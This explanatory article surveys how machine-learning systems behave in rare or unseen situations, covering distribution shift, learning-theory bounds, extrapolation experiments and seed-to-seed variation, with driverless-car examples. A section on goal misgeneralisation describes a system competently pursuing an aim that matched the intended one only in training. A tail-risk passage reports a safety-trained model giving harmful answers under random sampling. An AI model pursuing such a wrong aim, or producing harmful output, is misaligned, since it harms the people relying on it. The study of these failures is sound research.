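# How learned systems behave in rare situations their training did not cover

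## What counts as a rare or unseen situation

In machine learning, a computer fits a mathematical function, called a model, to examples, so that nobody has to write a rule for every case. The model takes an input, such as a camera image or a typed question, and returns an output, such as a steering command or an answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to reduce its average error on the examples. The examples are finite, and a system that stays in use for long will meet situations that were rare or absent among them. Its behaviour in those situations is hard to check in advance because they seldom turn up in tests.

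### Training, testing and use

In the simplest set-up, each example pairs an input with a right answer, and a formula called the loss measures the gap between the model's output and that answer. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the average loss, which is the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained this way, with a stretch of existing text as the input and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a numerical reward, but the algorithm still improves an average over whatever situations training supplies.

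The *training distribution* describes how likely each situation is to appear in the data a system learns from. The *deployment distribution* describes how likely each situation is to arise when the system is in use. The two are very different for a car that learned to drive in a desert city and then carries passengers in a snowy one. Any difference between them is called *distribution shift*. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. For example, snow becomes common, but the correct response to it does not change. In *concept shift*, the right answers themselves change, as they would if a legislature rewrote the rule for junctions without working signals.

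Developers usually judge a model by a *held-out test*, which measures its error on examples drawn from the training distribution but not used in training. A good score shows that the model has learned more than the particular examples it saw. It is little evidence of how the model handles situations that are rare in that distribution, because the test seldom includes them. A test of 10,000 random examples has about a 1% chance of including a situation that arises once in a million examples.

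The *support* of a distribution is the set of situations to which it gives more than zero probability. For continuous inputs such as images, any single input may have probability zero, so *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses a finer definition: a point lies in the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. The paper also shows that the training distribution doesn't determine the right answers outside the support, because any number of rules can agree on every situation inside it and disagree outside. No sample from inside the support, however large, can distinguish these rules. Chen and Xia can still measure the shift by pairing new situations with nearby ones from training and comparing the right answers within each pair, but this requires labelled examples of the new situations.

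### Four cases that are easy to confuse

People use "rare situation" for at least four different things, and a driverless car can run into all of them.

A situation can be rare but present in the training data. For example, a company with recordings of millions of junctions will probably have a few in which the traffic light has lost power, and these contain the right response, which is to treat the junction as a four-way stop. A model can still learn something from so few examples. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models understand rare words, accuracy fell sharply from the most frequent words to the least frequent, but it stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing, even for words that occurred only once in the training text. The models may have worked out the meaning from familiar word fragments, or one parameter update may have been enough. The models also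 differed from one another more on rare words than on common ones, by a factor of up to 3.8 on one task, so models with similar scores on common words can have quite different abilities on rare ones.

If no training drive included a flooded road, that situation lies outside the support, and the data contain no correct response to it. The car will still do something, which depends on how the function it learned from dry roads, puddles and rain happens to extend to deep water. Real events can be hard to classify. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, detected floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, slowed down and drove on. The filing does not mention training data, so the flood may have been new to the system or merely uncommon.

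The boundary is even blurrier for language models because their training text covers so much. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) therefore used a small, controlled setting in which the boundary could be identified with confidence. It trained a model from scratch, letter by letter, on simple stories written by GPT-4, which contain practically no spelling mistakes. It then put typing errors into a chosen share of the words, giving the model input that was essentially absent from its training data. Outside such controlled settings, nobody can list everything in the support of the training distribution. The term *out-of-distribution input* therefore covers both inputs outside the support and inputs so improbable under the training distribution that the training data provide little information about them.

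A situation can also be rare in training and then become common in use. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals in one day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars' procedure for requesting confirmation at such junctions, which had worked in smaller outages, caused a backlog and delays. Dead signals were not new to the cars but had become much more common. This was covariate shift, which can greatly increase error rates. Suppose a car mishandles one dead light in ten, and one junction in 100,000 has a dead light. Dead lights then cause an error at one junction in a million. If a blackout puts out the lights at one junction in ten, the same car, with its parameters unchanged, errs at one junction in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as often.

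In the remaining case, an ordinary input leads to a rare output. For example, a self-driving car might misjudge a familiar junction in ordinary weather once in a million passes. Language models can produce such rare outputs because the software normally picks each token by a random draw, so one question can lead to many different answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the *elicitation probability* of a query as the probability that an output sampled in reply to it shows a specified behaviour, which can be small without being zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that had been through safety training. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of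 the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. These figures show that rare outputs exist, but they don't measure how often everyday questions produce them, because the requests were all for harmful help.

The car's rare misjudgement is often a response to an input that is itself rare, such as low sun at one exact angle with a cyclist half hidden by a van. Whether an input counts as ordinary depends on how finely one describes it, and a description coarse enough to be useful ("this junction, by day, dry") will always group together inputs that differ in ways that affect the model's response.

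### What rarity does to training

Suppose that situation *i* makes up a fraction π*ᵢ* of the training data, and write *Lᵢ* for the model's loss on it. The average loss is

*L* = π₁*L*₁ + π₂*L*₂ + π₃*L*₃ + …

and its gradient is the sum of the separate gradients with the same weights:

∇*L* = π₁∇*L*₁ + π₂∇*L*₂ + π₃∇*L*₃ + …

A situation seen once in a million examples therefore has one millionth of the total weight in the average loss. If another situation fills half the data and has the same loss, cutting its loss by 0.0002% lowers the average as much as eliminating the rare situation's loss entirely. A situation outside the support has zero weight, so training never corrects what the model does there. The model's behaviour there is a by-product of corrections made elsewhere.

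In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) analyze a toy problem in which each class has its own parameter *w*, whose correct value is zero. After *t* steps of size α, plain gradient descent leaves a fraction (1 − απ)*ᵗ* of the original error in *w*, where π is the class's frequency. With α = 1, a class that makes up half the data has about a millionth of its original error after 20 steps, while a class that makes up one millionth of the data still has 37% after a million steps. Larger steps do not solve this, because they make training unstable on the most common class. The formula implies that the rare class's error eventually vanishes, so in this toy problem a low frequency only delays learning. In a real model, it can do lasting harm if training stops first or if the model lacks the capacity to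 fit everything.

Real networks share parameters between situations, and most developers of language models use Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Kunstner and colleagues compared the two algorithms on images of handwritten digits, with ten classes of about 5,000 images each, to which they added about 10,000 classes of five images each. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which formed half the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. The weight of one millionth therefore applies exactly to the quantity that training reduces, but only roughly indicates how fast a model learns.

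Token frequency still affects learning under Adam. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stays flat for a while, drops quickly, and then flattens out again. The drop comes substantially later for low-frequency tokens, and for some tokens it never comes. Rare words also tend to appear in harder sentences, which may explain part of the delay.

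Two things help models handle rare situations. First, a model can learn much of what it needs from common ones. For example, a car that handles ordinary four-way stops already has most of the skill for a junction where the traffic lights are out. Second, rare situations are numerous. In language, the *k*-th most frequent word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*k*, so infrequent words together account for a large share of the text. A model cannot reach a low average loss while failing on all the rare cases, although failing on almost any single one barely raises the average.

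### What rarity does in use

The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by *p*, the probability of failure per use. A failure with a probability of one in a million will happen about 1,000 times in a billion queries. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in service answer billions a day. The chance of at least one failure in *n* independent uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 0.1% in a test of 1,000 queries and 63% in a million queries. OpenAI had five of its models write new replies in roughly 100,000 real conversations. This gave a 95% chance of catching any misbehaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies, but a one-in-a-million failure would have less than a 10% chance of showing up.

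A learned system can fail in deployment in ways its testing missed, even without distribution shift. Jones and colleagues distinguish between deployments that bring riskier kinds of queries than the test contained and those that bring far more queries of the same kind. More representative test data addresses only the first problem.

Calculating the probability of at least one failure this way assumes that trials are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes this assumption for convenience and warns that a deployed system's outputs may be correlated, in which case the stated uncertainty would be too small. Correlation does not change the expected count of 1,000 failures, but it can make many of them happen close together. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one unusual storm can cause the same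 mistake in many places within an hour.

### Incompetence and the wrong aim

A system can fail in an unfamiliar situation because its skills no longer work there. A car in floodwater might brake erratically or lose track of its lane. A system can also fail while its skills still work, by pursuing the wrong aim. Suppose a car learned to follow the vehicle ahead because that was nearly always the safe course in training. On a flooded road, it might steer smoothly into deep water behind a high-wheeled lorry. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues an aim that matched the intended one only during training. "Aim" here describes a pattern in behaviour. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

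The distinction matters for safety because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can do far more harm than one that flounders, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. It also matters for repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring those results. Better predictions should make the system less incompetent, but if the scoring is biased, they also make it more effective at getting the wrong thing.

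In practice, a lack of ability and a wrong aim are often difficult to tell apart, because a wrong aim frequently harms performance too. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) raises this problem about several reported examples. In Waymo's flood incident, the car that saw water, slowed and carried on may have misjudged the depth, or its software may have put too much weight on making progress, and the published facts fit both explanations.

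### The question and the evidence that bears on it

The central question is how much training on a finite set of examples constrains a system's behavior in situations that were rare in or missing from that set. The average loss weights each situation by its frequency, which suggests that training constrains behavior only weakly in rare situations and not at all outside the support of the training distribution. However, above-chance accuracy on words seen only once suggests that training on common material can constrain behavior in rare situations more than this weighting implies.

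Several kinds of evidence help show how learned systems behave in situations their training did not cover. Mathematical theory sets limits on what can be determined from any finite sample. In controlled experiments, researchers withhold chosen situations from training, or repeat the training and check whether the resulting models agree. Comparisons across many models test whether those that score well on ordinary data also score well on rare or shifted data. Statistical methods estimate failure rates too low to observe directly, usually by assuming that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. Researchers also search for failures deliberately. Trials of warning methods measure how well a system can recognise an unfamiliar input and hold back. Driverless cars provide a public record of learned systems meeting situations their makers did not plan for. Biology offers a parallel, since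 natural selection also fits organisms to the environments they meet often and acts only weakly on traits that matter once in many generations.

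## What theory says finite training data can determine

The firmest results in learning theory concern average error on the training distribution. They assume that an algorithm sees *m* independent examples and then chooses a rule from a fixed collection, called a hypothesis class. The more flexible the class, the more easily one of its rules can fit the examples by luck. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension *V*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination of yes and no. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not for four, so their VC dimension is 3. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give a standard theorem that holds for every rule in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

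error ≤ training error + √( (4/*m*) × [*V* ln(2e*m*/*V*) + ln(4/δ)] )

With a million examples, *V* = 100 and δ = 5%, the square root is about 0.066. A rule that made no mistakes in training would err on at most 6.6% of new inputs from the same distribution.

### Regions that the sample misses

A model can have high average accuracy and still be wrong throughout a rare region of the input space. If the region has probability ε, the chance that *n* independent examples all miss it is (1 − ε)*ⁿ*, or about 37% if ε is one in a million and *n* is a million. A held-out test of the same size is just as likely to miss it. It takes about three million examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the region. Being wrong throughout the region lowers a model's accuracy by only one millionth, which is some 66,000 times smaller than the margin in the bound. Sharper bounds exist for models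 with no training errors, but no bound can rule out a mistake in a region with no examples in the sample.

One such region hardly matters, but there may be many. If 100,000 separate situations each have a probability of one in a million, together they make up 10% of what the system encounters. A million training examples will miss about 37,000 of them, which make up 3.7% of what the system encounters.

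Enough data eventually solves this problem for inputs within the support of the training distribution. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) gives a guarantee for a finite list of candidate rules over a countably infinite set of inputs, when every input has positive probability in training. Any two candidates that differ do so at some input that a long enough sample will include. The guarantee holds for any deployment distribution, even one in which the rarest training inputs are common. However, the sample may need to be very large, because it has to include the inputs that separate the candidates, however improbable they are.

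The same paper proves that learning can fail even when training draws from infinitely many different inputs, if it leaves some out. For example, training on every even number provides no information about whether a rule makes an exception for one odd number.

### Two functions that no sample can separate

The functions *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = *x* + *c* · max(0, |*x*| − 1) are identical for *x* between −1 and 1, because the extra term in *g* is zero there. At *x* = 10, *f* gives 10 and *g* gives 10 + 9*c*, which is 19 when *c* = 1 and −8 when *c* = −2. Changing *c* can make *g*(10) any number. If every training input lies between −1 and 1, neither more examples from that interval nor a held-out test on it can provide evidence for one value of *c* over another.

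A neural network needs only two ReLUs, the most common type of unit, to represent the extra term in *g*. Each ReLU computes max(0, *wx* + *b*), and max(0, |*x*| − 1) = max(0, *x* − 1) + max(0, −*x* − 1). If *c* is a parameter of the model, its gradient is proportional to this term, which is zero on every training input, so training leaves *c* at its initial value.

### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorem extends this point to all possible functions. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe each input, which makes eight possible inputs, and training reveals the right label for six. The other two can have four combinations of labels. Whatever an algorithm predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so on average it scores 50%. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the field, gives the general result that no classifier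 beats random guessing on average over all probability distributions. It notes that this assumes every distribution is equally likely.

The No Free Lunch theorems also apply to choosing between algorithms based on experience. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) treats a scientist who picks among favourite algorithms as one more learning algorithm, so the theorems give no prior reason to trust that scientist's choice over a rival's.

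The uniform average is strange, though, because nearly all the problems in it have no pattern. There are 2*ᴺ* ways to label *N* inputs with yes or no, but fewer than 2*ᴺ*⁻¹⁰ computer programs shorter than *N* − 10 bits. So fewer than one labelling in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than a list of its labels. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) instead gives more weight to problems with short descriptions, and proves that some algorithms then do better than others. The ideal algorithms of this kind are computable only in the limit, so real systems can at best approximate them.

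*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2022) argues that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of assumptions that the user supplies. One can then justify an algorithm by showing that it does as well as possible relative to those assumptions. This seems right, but choosing the assumptions is still difficult. For example, a preference for short rules can mislead in rare situations. If a car has only driven through puddles, its data fit both "drive on through surface water" and "drive on through surface water unless it is deep", but the first rule is shorter.

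### Choosing between two plausible candidates

No free lunch loses its force once one assumes that real problems have some structure. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, make an argument that survives this assumption, because it needs only two plausible candidates. Suppose that the candidates differ by a typical amount *d* within the range of the training data, and that random noise of size σ blurs each of *n* observations. For at least one of the two candidates, the probability that any test on those data identifies it correctly is at most

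Φ( √*n* · *d* / 2σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals ½ at zero. With 200 observations, σ = 0.5 and *d* = 0.071, the limit is 84%. With *d* = 0.01 it is 56%, barely better than a coin toss. For *f* and *g* above, *d* is zero and the limit is 50% however many observations one collects.

If *d* is above zero, enough data will separate the candidates, and the formula imposes no limit. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that *d* is above zero in several of their own experiments. Those experiments are still informative, because the models extrapolated badly even where the data could in principle have separated the candidates.

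In the simplest experiment, researchers trained a network to learn sin *x* from inputs between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. Its average error was 0.3% inside the training interval and 156% outside. They then gave an identical network the pair (sin *x*, cos *x*) instead of *x*, and its error was 0.3% both inside and outside. The pair has the same value at 2.5π as at π/2, which is inside the training interval. This worked because the true function repeats every 2π. A polynomial of degree nine can stay within about 1.1% of sin *x* on the training interval, and if that polynomial had been the true function, the second network's predictions outside the interval would have been wrong by 99.8%.

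The same pattern appeared in astronomical data. A network trained on 1,881 planets with small orbits learned to predict how long planets take to orbit their stars. Its error was 6.9% on planets like these and 79% on 481 planets with wider orbits. Kepler's third law is a straight line when written in logarithms, and a straight-line fit to the logarithms of the same measurements had an error of 3.8% on the wider orbits. A network given the logarithms still had an error of 61%, because nothing in its design made it continue the straight line.

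A good fit inside the training range was a poor guide to which assumption was right. In another experiment with periodic functions, assuming a frequency that was 10% off slightly lowered the error inside the range but raised the error outside it about 30-fold. Across 300 trials on sin *x*, the researchers compared two ways of choosing among four representations of the input. Cross-validation, which scores each option on held-back parts of the training data, picked the periodic one 81% of the time. Scoring the options on a narrow strip just outside the training interval picked it every time.

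In most of these cases the researchers knew the true law and could supply a representation that matched it. The experiments therefore show how much the choice of representation matters, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces a good one.

### Bounds on error after a shift

In practice, training and deployment usually overlap, and the shift between them is a matter of degree. Ben-David et al. (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, derived the best-known bound for this case. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is

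deployment error ≤ error on the training distribution + ½*d* + λ

Here *d* is a divergence between the training and deployment distributions. Any two rules in the hypothesis class disagree on some set of inputs, and the probability of that set can differ between training and deployment. The largest such difference, over all pairs of rules, is ½*d*. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on the two distributions that a single rule in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in the class does well on both distributions, so a good fit to the training data doesn't help in deployment.

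In the blackout example, dead traffic lights go from one junction in 100,000 to one in ten. If the class contains two rules that differ only at dead lights, ½*d* is at least 0.09999, so the bound allows the error rate to rise by about ten percentage points. The car mishandled one dead light in ten, so its error rate rose by only about one point, far less than the bound allows.

Developers can estimate *d* without labelled examples. They train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. Estimating λ usually takes at least some labelled examples from deployment, which they lack. Flexible models also weaken the bound. If the two distributions share no inputs and the model class is rich enough to separate them, ½*d* reaches 1, and the bound permits any error.

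*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that two weaker sets of conditions do not guarantee low error in deployment: covariate shift with a small λ, and covariate shift with a small divergence. In each case, for any algorithm and any sample size, there are problems on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half the deployment inputs wrong, even if it sees unlabelled inputs from deployment.

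An example from that work shows that a rule can fail in deployment even when the divergence is small. Closely spaced points lie along a line. Training uses the odd-numbered points, for which the right answer is always "no", and deployment uses the even-numbered points, for which it is always "yes". The class contains every rule of the form "yes below some threshold, no above it". Covariate shift holds because no point ever changes its answer. The divergence is tiny because any stretch of the line contains almost equal shares of the training and deployment points. Yet a rule that is perfect in training is wrong on nearly every deployment input. The failure shows up only in λ, which is close to 1.

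When deployment changes only how often familiar inputs occur, developers can reweight the training examples by multiplying each example's loss by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in training. In the blackout, each recorded dead light would count 10,000 times as much as before. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of this method converges on the right function even when the ratio has no upper limit, provided that very large ratios are rare enough. The ratio is defined only if every input that has some probability in deployment also has some probability in training, so reweighting can't make up for a flood that nobody recorded. Reweighting can also do harm. Ben David and colleagues found pairs of problems with indistinguishable training data where reweighting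 greatly improved the result on one problem and ruined the result on the other.

Unlabelled inputs from deployment have some value. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples an algorithm needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them much easier to collect.

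### Why trained models often do well anyway

Large neural networks often do very well on held-out tests, though theory of this kind would lead one to expect them to fail even there. Many of them can fit their training examples perfectly even when the labels are replaced with random ones. Their VC dimension is therefore at least as large as the sample, so the square root in the first bound exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The usual explanation for their success is *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over the many others that fit the data equally well.

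When many models fit the training data equally well, which one is learned depends partly on the training algorithm and the starting weights. Suppose a car's model computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is 1 if the road ahead is safe and *x*₂ is 1 if the vehicle in front keeps going. The right output is 1 if the road is safe and 0 otherwise. If the two features always agree in training, any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) raises both weights together and stops at (½, ½), the shortest weight vector that fits. A model that starts at (3, −2) already fits, so training doesn't change it. On a flooded road behind a high-wheeled lorry that keeps going, *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1, so the first model outputs ½ and the second outputs −2, while the right output is 0.

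The same thing happens in any linear model. Every step of gradient descent is a combination of training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction that is absent from those inputs. If they start at zero, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit. Large networks have no such tidy description, but they also tend to learn broad, slowly varying patterns before fine detail. Their random starting values still matter on unfamiliar inputs, as experiments that repeat the training have found. (Evolution has a counterpart in the way bodies develop, which makes some variants far more likely than others.)

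A preference for small or smooth solutions also helps explain *double descent*. As researchers add parameters to a model, its held-out error typically falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can only just fit every training example. Past that size the error often falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. At the peak, few solutions fit the training data, and the model has to bend sharply to pass through noisy examples. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find one of the smoother ones. Smoother solutions tend to predict new examples from the training distribution better, but there is no similar assurance outside the distribution's support, where the smoothest continuation may or may not be right.

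### How a piecewise-linear network continues

A network's architecture is another source of inductive bias, and for ReLU networks we can work out what happens beyond the data. Each unit's output is flat on one side of a breakpoint and slopes on the other, so with a single input the network's output is a chain of straight segments. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network with ten units on *x*² between −1 and 4, and its error in that range was at most 0.27. After the last breakpoint, such a network can only continue in a straight line. Even if it matched the curve's height and slope exactly at *x* = 4, it would give 64 instead of 100 at *x* = 10, and 784 instead of 10,000 at *x* = 100.

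With many inputs, the network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each, and the outermost regions extend infinitely. Rocha and colleagues review two theorems about how networks behave far out in this space. Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks approach a linear function along any straight path away from the origin. These networks can therefore extrapolate well if the true function is linear and the training data are varied enough, but they get most curved functions wrong. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. The gap between the scores of two classes grows in proportion to distance, and the usual formula for converting scores to confidence gives 99.995% for a gap of 10.

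Networks with other kinds of units extrapolate differently. The network that failed on sin *x* used tanh units, which level off, and its output levelled off too. These results may not apply to camera images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an unfamiliar image need not lie far outside the range of the training data. An image of a flooded road may lie in a gap between familiar images, where the output depends on how the network interpolates.

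### When extrapolation provably works

Theorists have proved that learning can succeed well outside familiar conditions if the true function has the right structure, such as sparsity, where the answer depends on only a few of the available features. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) considers a true rule that uses at most *k* of *n* features, and a learned rule that also uses at most *k* and fits all the training data. The learned rule then has low error on any new distribution that overlaps enough with training on the features the two rules use, even if all the other features change completely. The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so adding many irrelevant features only slightly increases the data needed. The overlap must include the features the *learned* rule uses, even if the true rule ignores them. If a model relies on the colour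 of the sky, for example, the guarantee does not apply when that colour is unlike any in training.

Smoothness is another. Holomorphic functions are smooth enough to equal a convergent power series around every point, even for complex inputs. If two of them agree on an interval, they must agree throughout any connected region that contains it and where both are holomorphic. This rules out the trouble with *f* and *g*, because *g* has kinks at 1 and −1 and so isn't holomorphic. However, establishing exact agreement would take infinitely many perfect observations, and small errors can grow quickly outside the interval. If a polynomial of degree *n* fits well between −1 and 1, its error at *x* = 10 can be roughly 20*ⁿ* times its largest error between −1 and 1.

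Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, found conditions that limit this growth. They consider functions of many variables, most of which have only a mild effect, with training inputs spread evenly over a box with sides from −1 to 1. With *m* noiseless examples, the largest error in a certain larger box shrinks roughly in proportion to *m*^(1 − 1/*p*), where *p* lies between 0 and 1 and can be smaller for smoother functions. With *p* = ½, doubling the data roughly halves the error. The larger box can also be bigger for smoother functions, and the result holds for every deployment distribution inside it.

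This is much stronger than a bound of the Ben-David type, whose penalty for the shift stays the same however much data is added. It also fits experiments by Adcock and colleagues, who trained networks on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on the equations of fluid flow. In both cases, the error outside the training distribution kept falling as data increased, though more slowly than the error inside it.

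The paper calls its smoothness condition a strong assumption, and its proofs use networks specially constructed to imitate polynomials, which differ from the networks in common use. Many quantities in physics and engineering meet the condition, but a rule for when to brake almost certainly doesn't, because the right answer changes abruptly when a puddle becomes too deep to cross.

### Applying a theorem to one trained model

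An impossibility theorem shows that every algorithm fails on some problem. It doesn't show that driving is one of those problems, and a particular car may handle its first flood well. A positive theorem covers every problem that meets certain conditions, but the training data alone can't confirm that those conditions hold in situations the data doesn't cover. Neither kind of theorem gives the probability that a particular model will be right in a new situation. Calculating that probability requires assuming how likely each possible problem is, and different assumptions give different answers.

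In one sense, a trained model's behaviour is not uncertain, because anyone who has the parameters can feed in an image of a flooded road and see which steering command comes out. But the training data don't settle whether that command is correct. To judge it, developers need other information, such as a recording of a real flood with the right response marked, or a physical model of how deep the water can be before driving through it is unsafe.

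## Experiments that withhold cases or repeat the training

Running a trained model on an unfamiliar input shows what the model does, but not whether that behaviour came from the training data or from chance in one training run. To find out, researchers can train the model again on the same data and compare the results. They can also take cases with known right answers out of the training data, retrain the model, and test it on those cases.

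### Changing only the random seed

Training uses random numbers, mainly to set the model's starting parameters and shuffle the examples. The computer generates these numbers from a starting number called the *random seed*. If two runs differ only in their seed and the resulting models give different answers for the same input, the data and the training method did not determine the answer.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score alike on held-out tests but behave differently in deployment. One of its examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and *D*, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is still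 susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/*D* per day. Early data therefore determine the growth rate but not β or *D* separately. For example, β = 1.2 with *D* = 1 and β = 0.25 with *D* = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. At the peak, however, about 1.5% of the population is infectious in the first case and 48% in the second. The pair that training returns depends on the initial value of *D*.

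Data can also mislead a model by consistently favoring a wrong rule. Surgeons often draw in ink around moles they suspect are cancerous, and one skin-cancer model came to rely on the ink. Models that differ only in their random seed should share a fault of this kind, so disagreement between them points to information missing from the data.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for such disagreement in deep networks. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times with different seeds. They also took BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images, and *fine-tuned* it (trained it further on a narrower task) 30 times. They then ran *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, in percentage points.

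| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightened | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On each model's most variable stress test, accuracy varied between runs about 20 times as much as it did on ordinary photographs. A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly predicted how well it would do on the altered ones.

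The medical results were less clear. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease differed more from one another on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test. Ten copies of a skin-condition model seemed to differ more on some skin types, but chance could explain most of those differences.

A model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records gave clearer results. The researchers trained fifteen versions, using five random seeds for each of three network designs, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure of accuracy. When the researchers altered the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that the diagnosis does not require, the scores fell and varied more. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly at different points in patients' records. A version trained without the time of day did just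 as well on ordinary records, so that information was not necessary for good performance on them.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports an even wider spread for a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Google's BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run began with the same pretrained model, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer changed. Accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

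In the training data, a sentence that shares its words with another usually follows from it, so a model can score well either by matching words or by using grammar. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work in which the 100 models fell into two groups, one for each strategy. The groups lie in separate basins of the loss, with higher loss between them, so a run that settles in one basin is unlikely to move to the other.

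D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times on the same task. Ordinary accuracy again varied by only about one point, but results on the stress tests depended on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed, so fine-tuning had not removed the chance differences from pretraining.

Some of the spread between runs can come from the test itself, because some models score better on a small test set by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, corrected for this in a comparison of 1,000 image classifiers. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was only 0.034 percentage points on photographs like those in training, but 0.257 points, more than seven times as large, on sketches of the same kinds of object. This confirms that models differ more after a shift, but the differences can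 still be small. If accuracies follow a bell curve, about 95% of the models were within half a point of the average even on sketches. Differences as large as those in McCoy and colleagues' experiment probably require a test that isolates the feature on which the runs differ.

### Repeats on newer and larger models

The BERT models have at most 340 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. Later experiments on the effect of model size have had mixed results.

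van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, pretrained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds for each size. Two of the nine largest models suffered sudden jumps in loss during training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that the finished versions of these two made markedly different predictions from the rest.

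Larger models seem to lose some of the disagreement between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how closely models trained from different seeds agreed in their next-token predictions. Models of every size disagreed more and more for part of training, but only the larger ones later moved back towards agreement. Agreement came sooner and more reliably for frequent tokens than for infrequent ones.

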